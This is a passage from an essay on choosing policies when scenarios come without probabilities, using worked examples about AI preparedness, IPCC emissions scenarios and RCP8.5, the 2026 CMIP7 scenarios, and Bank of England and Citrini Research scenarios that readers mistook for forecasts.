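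The fifth step uses probabilities without requiring anyone to say which ones are right. Lempert and colleagues distinguish a probability that describes the world from one that only helps to summarise results. For example, an analyst might find that one policy beats another for anyone who thinks strong warming is more likely than weak warming, which is useful both to people who think so and to people who don't.

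There is little evidence yet on whether the method leads to better decisions in the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is recent, and that the policies it informs will take decades to play out. Its developers have written that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, but does not determine the best strategy. Someone still has to choose a strategy, and there are several rules for doing so without probabilities.

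### One table, three answers

Suppose a government is choosing between doing little about AI, hedging by training a small emergency team, and preparing heavily. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing and any damage. Heavy preparation leads to smaller losses if progress is fast, because some of what the government builds would then pay for itself.

| Policy | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if progress is fast | Worst loss | Largest regret |
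|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Hedge | 10 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Prepare heavily | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

A minister who wants to minimise the worst possible loss will prepare heavily, since she can then lose at most £40 billion. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule because he worried about how anyone could specify the probabilities.

A minister who wants to minimise her largest possible regret will hedge. If progress is slow, hedging costs £10 billion more than the best policy, which is to do little. If progress is fast, hedging costs £20 billion more than the best policy, which is heavy preparation. Each of the other policies could leave her with a regret of at least £40 billion.

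A minister who is willing to give fast progress a probability *p* can compare the average losses:

Do little: 100p

Hedge: 10 + 40p

Prepare heavily: 40 − 10p

Doing little has the lowest average loss if *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. Hedging is best from there up to 60%, and heavy preparation is best above 60%.

So all three policies are reasonable under some rule or some probability, and leaving out the probabilities hasn't made the choice neutral. The minister who looks only at the worst loss chooses the same policy as someone who thinks fast progress has more than a 60% chance. If she doesn't believe that, she needs another reason to spend so much.

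Savage called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic" and objected that a person who follows it may go on acting in complete ignorance however much evidence arrives. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, agrees that the rule can lead people to ignore the results of a trial, and prefers to minimise regret. But in the government's case, the regret rule has a similar fault. If new evidence cut the chance of fast progress to one in a million, a minister who followed either rule would keep the same policy unless she removed fast progress from the table.

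The regret rule also has a problem of its own, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose an official adds a crash programme that would lose £90 billion if progress were slow and £5 billion if it were fast. Its largest regret is £90 billion, so a minister following the rule would reject it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss under fast progress from £30 billion to £5 billion, which raises the largest regret from hedging to £45 billion. The largest regret from heavy preparation stays at £40 billion, so the minister switches from hedging to heavy preparation. Manski replies that the context of a decision matters and that there is no virtue in always ignoring rejected options. That may be right in theory, but in a ministry the regret rule would let whoever writes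 the list of options influence the result.

### Break-even probabilities

The figures of 1/6 and 60% are break-even probabilities, at which two policies are equally good on average. If a more cautious policy costs *c* extra when progress is slow and saves *b* when it is fast, the break-even probability is:

p* = c / (c + b)

Hedging costs £10 billion more than doing little if progress is slow and saves £50 billion if it is fast, so the two policies have equal expected costs when the probability of fast progress is 10/60, or about 17%. Heavy preparation costs £30 billion more than hedging if progress is slow and saves £20 billion if it is fast, so those two are equal at 30/50, or 60%.

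With these numbers, people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the odds. An adviser who puts fast progress at 20% and another who puts it at 55% should both recommend the hedge. A third who says 10% would rather do little, but she might accept the hedge because, by her own estimate, it loses only £4 billion more on average. An adviser who says 90% would give up more by accepting it, since he expects hedging to lose £15 billion more than heavy preparation.

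Lempert and colleagues reproduce a chart from a climate study that shows how likely drastic climate damage and high climate variability would have to be before a government should abandon a particular robust strategy. The study found that most of the other uncertainties it considered made little difference to the choice. Experts who accept that result can concentrate on these two probabilities.

To use a break-even probability, the minister still has to judge whether the chance of fast progress is above or below 1/6, though this is easier than giving an exact figure. She also needs to trust the estimates of the losses. If doing little would lose £1,000 billion under fast progress instead of £100 billion, the break-even probability for hedging falls from about 17% to about 1%. People who agree on the odds may therefore still favour different policies if they disagree about how bad fast progress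 would be.

Sometimes they can avoid the disagreement by finding a better policy. The strategies in the climate chart include signals for when a government should change how fast it cuts emissions. Suppose our government could likewise hedge now and expand its preparations at the first signs of fast progress, losing £12 billion if progress were slow and £38 billion if it were fast. Of the four policies, this one has the smallest worst loss and the smallest regret, and it has the lowest average loss for anyone who puts the probability of fast progress between about 16% and 78%. It depends on the signs appearing early enough for the government to act on them, which is hard to count on if progress is very fast.

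### The scenarios do the work of weights

All these calculations depend on which scenarios are in the table. Doing little wins under every rule if planners leave out fast progress as implausible, while heavy preparation wins if they leave out slow progress. Wright and Goodwin give the example of a scenario set in which economic growth ranges from −1% to 4%, and ask how anyone can be sure that this range covers everything. A policy that looks robust across that range may fail if growth falls to −3%.

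Adding an extreme scenario can distort the choice too. Suppose planners include a disaster that would cost £480 billion if the government did little, £500 billion if it hedged and £490 billion if it prepared heavily. The policies hardly differ in this scenario, but it now produces every policy's worst loss, so a minister who follows the worst-case rule would switch from heavy preparation to doing little. A minister who minimises regret would still hedge, but she would switch to heavy preparation if the disaster cost £1,000 billion, £900 billion and £500 billion respectively. Neither minister can give a far-fetched disaster a small weight, so they have to either include it in full or leave it out.

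Ranges of probabilities don't fully solve this problem. The cautious person in Ellsberg's example judged each bet by its lowest average payout across the range. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence, since it ignores how well a policy does across the moderate ones.

Another approach is to count the scenarios in which a policy does acceptably well. Mengesha and colleagues applied a version of this to AI crises. They wrote scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and varied each kind by three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list and counted how often each passed five tests.

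Most of the tests put the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. On that test, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share. No capability had more than two ratings, and the researchers regard the ranking as an illustration. If a fuller study found the same pattern, a government could start improving coordination before it agreed on how likely each scenario was.

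But the count depends on which scenarios are in the collection. Mengesha and colleagues call leaving out weights "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios becomes the weighting. They note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning were about terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists would have passed in 80% of them, however likely terrorism was. Mengesha and colleagues' own collection leans towards severe cases, because they kept the most severe scenario when several had the same features. It also fits the UK government's take-off future better than its slow one.

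Mogensen and Thorstad make the same objection in general terms. If a policy scores 1 in scenarios where it does acceptably well and 0 in the rest, the share of scenarios it passes equals its average score when every scenario is equally likely. A planner who counts scenarios therefore seems to have brought back equal weights, which are just as arbitrary here. Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. Perhaps no single distribution is correct, in which case counting them is different from giving each a chance of being correct. They admit that this reply doesn't work for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

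Someone also has to decide what "acceptably well" means. If the government can accept a loss of £50 billion, hedging and heavy preparation pass in both scenarios. If it can accept only £40 billion, only heavy preparation passes in both. At £30 billion, each policy passes in just one scenario.

Lempert and colleagues accept that their approach also involves such judgements, and write that it is in many respects more subjective than predicting first. Analysts choose the models and the range of inputs, and their sense of what is politically possible affects which policies they test. Lempert and colleagues see an advantage in this, because officials have to decide openly which futures they will remain exposed to, and critics can ask which models, inputs and policies the analysts neglected. They still think predicting first is probably more useful where science can set firm limits on the problem,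 or where there is little chance of hedging against several dangers at once.

Every government will remain exposed to some risk. For our government, hedging means accepting a loss of £50 billion if AI progress is fast. Its ministers can choose to hedge without agreeing on a probability, but they would find that choice hard to defend to anyone who thought fast progress was nearly certain.

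## The climate emissions scenarios published without probabilities

Climate scientists have published emissions scenarios without probabilities for more than a quarter of a century, long enough to see how readers use them. In 2000 the IPCC released 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say how likely any of them was. Climate researchers were arguing about that decision in *Nature* by 2001, and the American president had joined the argument by 2026.

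### Forty scenarios and no best guess

A climate model needs figures for future emissions to project warming. Six modelling groups turned four narratives about the 21st century into numerical emissions scenarios. The narratives differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Scenarios based on the same narrative formed a family. None of the scenarios included new policies aimed at climate change.

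The IPCC told users that there was no single most likely, "central" or "best-guess" scenario, and recommended that they work with several. It also warned them not to assume that scenarios common in the literature were likely. Many researchers had used an older IPCC scenario, IS92a, as their reference, and published scenarios might cluster around one level of emissions only for that reason.

The IPCC said it used scenarios partly because some complex systems are inherently unpredictable. In the modelling, two scenarios with very different economies and populations ended the century with almost the same emissions, at 13.5 and 13.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while scenarios with the same population and economic growth ended far apart because they assumed different energy systems. These results are a good reason not to rely on one storyline, but a weaker reason to withhold a probability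 from a class of scenarios, such as all the futures that reach a given level of emissions.

The IPCC's descriptions of its scenarios were also hard to reconcile. It assigned them no probabilities but called them all "equally sound" and treated them as "equally possible". Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, collected these statements and found that some of the scenarios' developers had elsewhere described one family as "dynamics-as-usual", which sounds a lot like a best guess.

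Schenk and Lensink also doubted that the scenarios were equally possible. In several of them, average income in some regions grew by more than 3% a year for a century, which would make people about 19 times richer. As they read the historical record, no country had kept up growth of more than 3% for even half a century. They accepted that such growth was not strictly impossible, but thought the IPCC had given too little reason to believe it.

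In 2001 the IPCC's next major assessment combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. Webster and colleagues (2003) point out that the assessment gave this range without probabilities, although IPCC guidance had encouraged quantifying uncertainty as far as possible and the assessment did so for some other results. Stephen Schneider, the most prominent critic of the missing probabilities, had co-written that guidance.

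### The exchange in *Nature*

Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. A government would prepare very differently for 1.4 °C of warming than for 5.8 °C, and it could not choose between them from the range alone. Schneider combined the emissions scenarios with results from climate models to estimate the chance of passing a warming threshold. His estimate depended heavily on which models he included.

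The weights on the scenarios matter just as much. Suppose warming has a 5% chance of passing 3 °C if emissions are low, 45% if they are medium and 70% if they are high. Someone who thinks the three levels are equally likely will put the overall chance at 40%. Someone who agrees about the physics but gives the levels probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% will put it at 27.5%. If the IPCC supplies no weights, each reader has to invent some, and may not notice doing it.

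Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They held that probabilities suit the natural sciences, where researchers can repeat a measurement and count the results, but not the future of a society. They also argued that social and economic variables can't be combined freely. In an example that Schenk and Lensink take from them, a world with no economic growth would not also have rapid technological change.

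The point about repeated measurements doesn't apply to subjective probabilities, which Schneider was asking for. The point about combinations is correct, and an analyst who drew values for economic growth and technological change separately at random would produce many absurd scenarios. But the analyst can avoid this by using conditional probabilities, which take more work to produce.

The physical and social halves of the problem do differ, though, because published forecasts may lead governments to cut emissions but can't change the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. The effect on governments was less of a difficulty here because the IPCC had already assumed no new climate policies. Experts could have estimated how likely each level of emissions was on that assumption.

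Barrie Pittock and two colleagues joined the exchange later in 2001 with a letter to *Nature* arguing that probabilities would help people plan for climate change. Their point is easiest to see for someone who has to build something. An engineer who is laying a storm drain can study every scenario, but still has to choose one diameter of pipe. If the pipe is wide enough for the worst scenario, the city pays for capacity it will probably never use, and the engineer can't judge whether that is worth the money without some idea of how improbable the worst scenario is. (Starting from the policy, as Lempert and colleagues later proposed, wouldn't always spare the engineer that judgement.)

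### Adding the weights afterwards

During this argument, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper worked out a probability distribution for the IPCC's range by running a simple climate model many times. According to the IPCC (2007), they used expert judgement to decide how likely different values were for the climate's sensitivity, the ocean's uptake of heat, the effect of sulphate pollution and the carbon cycle. They gave the emissions scenarios equal weight.

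Wigley and Raper (2001) found a 90% chance that the world would warm by 1.7 to 4.9 °C from 1990 to 2100 if governments adopted no policies to limit warming. Warming near either end of the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C was very unlikely.

The ends of the range have low probabilities even when every scenario has the same weight, because reaching them takes a combination of extremes. Warming near 5.8 °C needed both very high emissions and a very sensitive climate. Similarly, only one of the 36 possible rolls of two dice gives a total of 12, while six give a total of 7. Even on the IPCC's own materials, the values between 1.4 and 5.8 °C were far from equally likely, though a reader who saw only the range might have assumed they were about equal.

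Equal weights are still a choice, and they can be arbitrary. The IPCC's 40 scenarios originally fell into seven groups, two of which relied mainly on fossil fuels. In March 2000, at a meeting in Kathmandu to approve the summary for policymakers, the IPCC merged these two groups into one without changing any emissions figures. Anyone who gave each group equal weight would have put the chance of a fossil-fuelled future at 2/7 (29%) before the meeting and 1/6 (17%) after it. Wigley and Raper avoided this problem by weighting individual scenarios, but their result still depended on how many scenarios of each kind the modelling teams happened to have written.

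Other researchers tried to estimate the likelihood of different emissions levels directly. Webster and colleagues argued for doing this regularly, with consistent, well-documented methods, so that later readers can follow how scientists' understanding has changed. A more recent paper, *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, runs a model of the economy and energy system many times with different assumptions, then compares the resulting emissions with those that would produce each of the standard climate scenarios. This gives an estimate of the scenarios' relative likelihood, which is meant to help people who have to adapt to climate change with limited resources.

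None of these estimates became a standard part of the scenarios, which remained in use without probabilities. Researchers who wanted probabilities had to find a paper that supplied them and decide whether to trust it.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate researchers published a new set of four pathways for the IPCC's next assessment. The highest was called RCP8.5 because, by 2100, greenhouse gases and other human influences would be adding about 8.5 watts of heat to every square metre of the Earth. Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather later ran its emissions through a current climate model and found median warming of 4.9 °C by 2100, measured from the late 19th-century level.

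RCP8.5's developers meant it as a high-end pathway that assumed heavy coal use and no policy to limit emissions. Many researchers and journalists nonetheless called it "business as usual" and presented its effects as what would happen if current trends continued.

A researcher who wants to know what climate policy achieves needs a future without it for comparison, and RCP8.5 was an obvious candidate. But many futures without climate policy are possible, and RCP8.5's emissions were near the top of that range. It described what could happen without policy, but people came to read it as what will happen without policy, and then often simply as what will happen.

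If the publishers of a set of scenarios don't choose a reference, someone else probably will, as had already happened with the earlier scenarios. Schenk and Lensink mention a 2004 book that treated the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's groups as business as usual, which they attribute to a lack of guidance. They also report that when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, planned its next environmental outlook, officials from every member country except the Netherlands asked for a single reference scenario.

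In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters, another climate researcher, objected in *Nature* to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" and asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. By then coal use was no longer following the growth that RCP8.5 assumed, and clean energy had become much cheaper.

Such a label can mislead people even when the calculations are correct. Suppose a study finds that floods would cost a country £10 billion a year under RCP8.5 and £4 billion under a middling pathway. Both estimates may be sound, given their assumptions. But if the government publishes only the first and calls it the cost of taking no further action, it is making a forecast the researchers did not make, and it may spend too much on flood defences and too little on something else.

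### Reasons to study the high end

Researchers who defend extreme scenarios usually say that risk depends on an outcome's severity as well as its likelihood. Climate damage may grow much faster than temperature, so an unlikely future can account for a large share of the expected harm. *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks* (Stott et al., 2026) argues that policymakers and citizens need a full analysis of what is at stake to understand why cutting emissions is urgent.

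The risk argument for studying high-end scenarios is strong, but it depends on a probability. If a severe future would cost £2,000 billion and has a 5% chance of happening, its expected cost is £100 billion, twice that of a milder future with a 50% chance of costing £100 billion. If the severe future has only a 1% chance, its expected cost is £20 billion, less than the milder future's £50 billion. So someone who defends RCP8.5 as a way of studying risk has at least as much reason to want a rough likelihood as someone who thinks researchers have overused it.

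Another defence of RCP8.5 is that lower emissions could also cause severe warming. The climate could turn out to be more sensitive than scientists expect, or warmer soils and oceans could release more carbon or absorb less. A study of what 4.5 °C would do to harvests is therefore useful even if the world never burns as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes. This is a good reason to study high temperatures, but it doesn't justify calling RCP8.5 "business as usual".

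Climate modellers also have a more practical reason to use a very high emissions scenario, and it doesn't depend on how probable the scenario is. A model produces its own random weather, which can hide the effect of small differences in emissions, so modellers need more runs to tell one low scenario from another. In a very high scenario, the effect of greenhouse gases stands out clearly.

### The 2026 scenarios

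Every six or seven years, climate-modelling groups around the world run a coordinated set of simulations, which the IPCC uses in its assessments. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round. They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

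The new set still has no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have recently produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but say that these depend on choices of method and subjective judgements that are not widely shared. Their objection is that experts disagree about the probabilities, whereas Grübler and Nakicenovic argued that probabilities don't apply to society at all.

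The scenario set still reflects judgments about likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood. They designed the highest scenario to be "as high as plausible" and the lowest to be "as low as plausible", and they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. This is a considerable change from 2000, when the IPCC called its scenarios equally sound. The developers are now willing to rank the scenarios roughly by likelihood, but not to assign probabilities.

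They also call plausibility subjective, admit that the real future may fall outside their range, and point out that all seven scenarios assume climate change does no damage to the economy. That assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios, where the damage would be greatest and might itself reduce emissions.

The full climate simulations were still under way when Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, estimated the results with a simple climate model. The temperatures are increases since the late 19th century:

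| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.3 °C | 1.7–3.3 °C |
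| Low | Stronger policy keeps warming likely below 2 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
| Low-to-negative | Cuts start late, then removals exceed emissions | 1.7 °C | 1.2–2.5 °C |
| Very low | Cuts are as fast as plausible | 1.6 °C | 1.1–2.5 °C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues had used preliminary figures to estimate a range of about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C, so the two estimates agree fairly well. The previous set of scenarios ranged from 1.5 to 4.7 °C in the same climate model. The top of the range had barely changed over three earlier generations of scenarios, and this was the first time it had fallen.

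The last column of the table gives only conditional probabilities. If emissions follow the medium scenario, there is a 90% chance that warming in 2100 will be between 2.2 and 3.9 °C. The table doesn't give the chance that emissions will follow that scenario. Climate scientists have in effect taken the approach Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted, assigning probabilities to the physics but not to society.

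The split makes the headline range of 1.6 to 3.3 °C easy to misread. Both figures are medians, so warming could exceed 3.3 °C. In the high scenario, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 4.4 °C by 2100, and even in the medium scenario it has a 25% chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150.

Van Vuuren and colleagues say expressly that readers should not consider the medium scenario "most likely", though it is the scenario most likely to be mistaken for a forecast. They intend it as a benchmark, to show how much difference stronger or weaker policies would make. It extends the policies that governments had officially put in place by 2025 and ignores their pledges to do more.

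### Trump's claim

On 16 May 2026, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that experts had "admitted" their earlier climate projections "were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Yandell (2026) judged this misleading in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, an article for FactCheck.org. Researchers revise the scenarios on a regular schedule, and this revision partly reflected global progress in moving away from fossil fuels. A Carbon Brief fact-check called such claims about the retired scenario false.

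The fact-checkers are right that retiring a scenario doesn't refute it. The old projection was a conditional estimate of how much the world would warm if emissions rose by a particular amount. Showing that it was wrong would require evidence that those emissions would cause less warming. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same climate model, so the drop in the top figure, from 4.7 to 3.3 °C, comes entirely from assuming lower emissions.

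Progress explains only part of the drop, however. Hausfather compares SSP5-8.5 with the path that current policies imply, which is about 1.7 °C cooler. He attributes around 0.7 °C of that gap to progress in reducing emissions, and the remaining 1 °C or so to SSP5-8.5 never having been particularly likely. Supporters who credit climate policy with the entire drop are therefore also misreading the scenarios.

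Trump's claim fits fairly well anyone who told the public that the world was heading for RCP8.5, because that was a forecast and it now looks wrong. The scenario's developers made no such forecast, but they had not published a probability that would have proved it. If they had written in 2011 that emissions had perhaps a 5% to 15% chance of rising this high without new policies, they could have pointed to that figure in 2026. Instead, their defenders had to explain to the public what a scenario is, which is much harder to do in reply to a social media post.

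### What each side can take from it

Schneider worried that readers would supply their own likelihoods, and they did so with two successive generations of scenarios, both times choosing one near the top of the range. They did this even though the IPCC had told them plainly that there was no best guess.

A probability might not have stopped researchers from treating RCP8.5 as the expected future, since people who overlook a written caveat can overlook a percentage too. In 2001, Wigley and Raper published probabilities in a leading journal showing that the top of the IPCC's range was very unlikely. A decade later, many researchers still treated RCP8.5, the highest of the new pathways, as the expected future. This is only weak evidence about what a probability printed beside RCP8.5 would have done, because Wigley and Raper's probabilities covered an older set of scenarios and were published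 separately from it.

Planners can also fairly say that the probabilities might have been poor. Much of the fall in expected emissions came from cheap solar power, wind power and batteries, and an expert panel in 2000 could easily have failed to predict how cheap they would become. The panel would then have given the high scenario too high a probability, with the IPCC's authority behind it. Forecasters would answer that the panel could have published a wide range and revised it every few years. Readers could then have followed the high pathway's falling probability, as Webster and colleagues wanted, instead of hearing in 2026 that it had gone from plausible to implausible.

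Schenk and Lensink feared that a full probability distribution would draw everyone's attention to the middle, so they suggested simpler verbal labels, such as "extremely optimistic" for a scenario in which poor countries catch up very quickly. Labelling RCP8.5 "unlikely, high-risk" would have required no more agreement among experts than Van Vuuren and colleagues needed to say that their outer scenarios were less likely than the others. The label would also have made it hard to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

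The new names are a missed opportunity in this respect. "High" and "medium" are much clearer than "SSP5-8.5", but they describe emissions, not likelihood, and a reader could easily take "medium" to mean "most likely". The developers state in a technical paper that it isn't the most likely scenario, but few of those readers will open the paper.

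## Why readers take one scenario for the forecast

Readers of economic scenarios also treat them as forecasts, and there are several well-documented cases involving the Bank of England. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates to target 2% inflation, usually publishes a central forecast. In May 2020 and April 2026, the committee thought the future was too uncertain for a central forecast and published scenarios instead.

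### The only one with full numbers

In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2020) set out a "plausible illustrative economic scenario" in which the government relaxed its lockdown over the summer and the UK economy shrank by 14% that year, then grew by 15% in 2021. The Bank called the scenario "highly conditional" and judged that the risks were mainly of a worse outcome.

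Three accounts of the Bank of England's scenario kept some form of caveat, but anyone who skimmed them would have come away with a prediction. *Bank of England* (2020), in the London newspaper City AM, put the subheading "Bank predicts worst slump in 300 years" above a sentence that had the word "scenario" in quotation marks. In the BBC's *Bank of England warns of sharpest recession on record* (2020), the main story reported that the economy was "expected to contract by 14%", while the economics editor explained further down that the Bank wasn't confident enough to call its figures a forecast. *Bank of England Monetary Policy Report May 2020* (2020), from the Scottish charities' body SCVO, listed "key predictions" under the heading "An illustrative scenario".

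This was partly because the committee had worked out only one path in full. It gave figures for output, unemployment and inflation over several years, but for other futures it estimated only how much the results would change if particular assumptions changed. A charity that needed an unemployment figure for its budget could copy the scenario's. Another of the Bank's committees similarly used the scenario to judge whether British banks could absorb their losses.

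Alarming newspaper headlines presented the scenario as the expected outcome, but some economists thought it was too optimistic to be a forecast. Davies (2020), in *Bank of England's V-shaped scenario differs from the Fed's view*, argued that the committee had probably picked the least bad feasible path, and that an unbiased central projection would have been considerably worse.

The readers had some excuse for taking the scenario for the forecast. Alan Taylor, who joined the committee in 2024, pointed out in a speech, *Central reservations* (2026), that the scenario was "central" in one obvious way, since it was the only one and rested on the committee's best guess at the time.

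### The middle one

By April 2026, war between the United States and Iran had pushed up energy prices, and nobody knew for how long. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee published three scenarios in that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), "without any one being designated as a central projection". The scenarios differed in energy prices and in "second-round effects", where workers seek higher wages and companies raise other prices in response to higher energy prices.

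| Scenario | Oil price | Second-round effects | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peaks at $108 a barrel, then falls quickly | None | A little over 3.5% |
| B | Peaks at $108, then falls more slowly | Modest | A little over 3.5% |
| C | Peaks at $130 and stays high | Strong | Over 6% |

The market news site investingLive relabelled the Bank of England's three scenarios "mild", "moderate" and "severe" in *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026). According to Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, thought scenario B was the most likely, and around half of the other members who voted to hold interest rates also put most weight on it.

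The committee's minutes, in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026), show less support for B. Bailey put most weight on it, though he expected slightly weaker second-round effects and gave some weight to C. Of the seven others who voted to hold, only Sarah Breeden and Clare Lombardelli clearly favoured B. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally, Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C, and Taylor leaned towards A. Swati Dhingra wasn't strongly attached to any scenario, and Catherine Mann expected larger second-round effects than the scenarios showed.

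Taylor later worked out that the Bank's usual method would have put its central forecast between A and B. C was much further out, and options traders saw only about a 1 in 20 chance of energy prices at least as high as C's. The set therefore had two fairly central scenarios and one extreme one, though readers could take the labels A, B and C to mean a low, a middle and a high case.

### The one called central

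In its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank went back to a central projection, with "milder" and "adverse" scenarios alongside it. The committee called the projection a reasonable baseline but warned that the three paths did not reflect the full distribution of risks. It also thought the risks to inflation were tilted upwards.

The projection was a conditional claim. If interest rates and energy prices followed the paths that financial markets implied, inflation would rise to 3.2% by the end of the year. An AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *Bank of England warns on inflation after freezing rate* (2026) reported that the Bank had "forecast" a peak of 3.2%, and left out the condition. (It did add that inflation could reach 4.5% if the conflict escalated.)

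This is a milder mistake than the other two, because the Bank intends its central projection to be close to a best guess. But the condition turned out to matter. Energy prices kept rising, inflation was already 3.5% in September, and by the November edition of the *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) the committee expected around 5% by the middle of 2027. Only readers who remembered the condition as well as the "3.2%" had a reason to change their plans when oil became more expensive.

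### The most vivid one

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo written as if in June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have taken over so much white-collar work that consumer spending has collapsed. American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen by 38%. The firm wrote at the top that this was "a scenario, not a prediction", and hoped it would prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely bad outcomes.

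The next day the financial news site Invezz (2026) ran the headline "Citrini research: S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". According to CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*, the memo helped push the S&P 500 down by more than 1%, and large companies it named lost 4% to 8% of their value. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. By Krugman's account, the play panicked thousands of listeners even though the programme occasionally told them it was a drama.

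The headline was plainly a misreading, but the fall in share prices may not have reflected one. Investors who expected a 38% crash would have sold far more heavily. If they had raised their probability of such a crash by 2.6 percentage points, prices would have fallen by about 1%, since 0.026 × 38% is roughly 1%. That could be a sensible response to a danger they had overlooked. Other news may also have contributed, since two days earlier the American government had replaced some of its tariffs with a new 10% tariff on all its trading partners.

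Vividness probably explains why this scenario spread so widely. An account of 2028 in which AI changed little would not have gone viral, however likely it was. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, took the memo seriously enough to publish a rebuttal based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026). Such data can make a crisis in 2028 look unlikely, but Citrini Research had already described it as unlikely.

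### What might stop it

The Bank of England had received advice on this problem two years before the April scenarios. In 2023 it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. It published his review in 2024 and accepted all 12 recommendations. The Bank had long published fan charts, which show a most likely path surrounded by shaded bands for the less likely ones. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported that he wanted the Bank to scrap these charts, partly because the public took little notice of them, and to play down the central forecast by regularly publishing alternative scenarios.

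The fan charts suggest that printing probabilities doesn't stop people from fixing on one path. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, expected scenarios to have the same problem. In *The Bernanke Review: Responses from Bank of England Watchers*, a collection of essays, he predicted that if the Bank put one scenario on each side of a central projection, the public and the media would ignore both and focus on the central projection.

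Goodhart sometimes considered having the Bank of England publish an even number of scenarios, two or four, and no central projection, so that readers would have to think for themselves. He rejected the idea as politically impossible because of the "howl of rage" that would follow. He seems to have been too pessimistic. When the Bank dropped its central forecast in April 2026, Taylor found the reaction mostly positive. But a broker complained in Pepperstone's *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) that the Bank had given no signal at all, since inflation could peak anywhere between 3.6% and 6.2%.

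The April set had three scenarios, so it only partly tested Goodhart's idea. An even number would have removed the obvious middle scenario, but readers of four scenarios can still average the inner two. Requiring an even number may also force authors to add a scenario they don't need or drop one they do.

The Bank also tried neutral names in April, using letters for its scenarios. A letter doesn't imply that a scenario is normal, as "baseline" does, but it doesn't describe the scenario either, so readers make up their own labels. investingLive made up three, and Reuters (2026) accurately called Scenario A "least inflationary". RCP8.5 also had a neutral name, and people still called it "business as usual". The Bank could have used names like "energy prices fall quickly" and "energy prices stay high". These are longer and give no likelihoods, but they are harder to mistake for a ranking from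 normal to extreme.

Taylor suggests that the Bank could publish guidance on the probabilities of its scenarios. Even rough figures would have helped in April. A reader who treated the three scenarios as equally likely would have expected inflation to peak at about 4.5% on average (taking 3.6% for A and B and 6.2% for C). A reader who gave C a 5% chance and split the rest between A and B would have expected about 3.7%.

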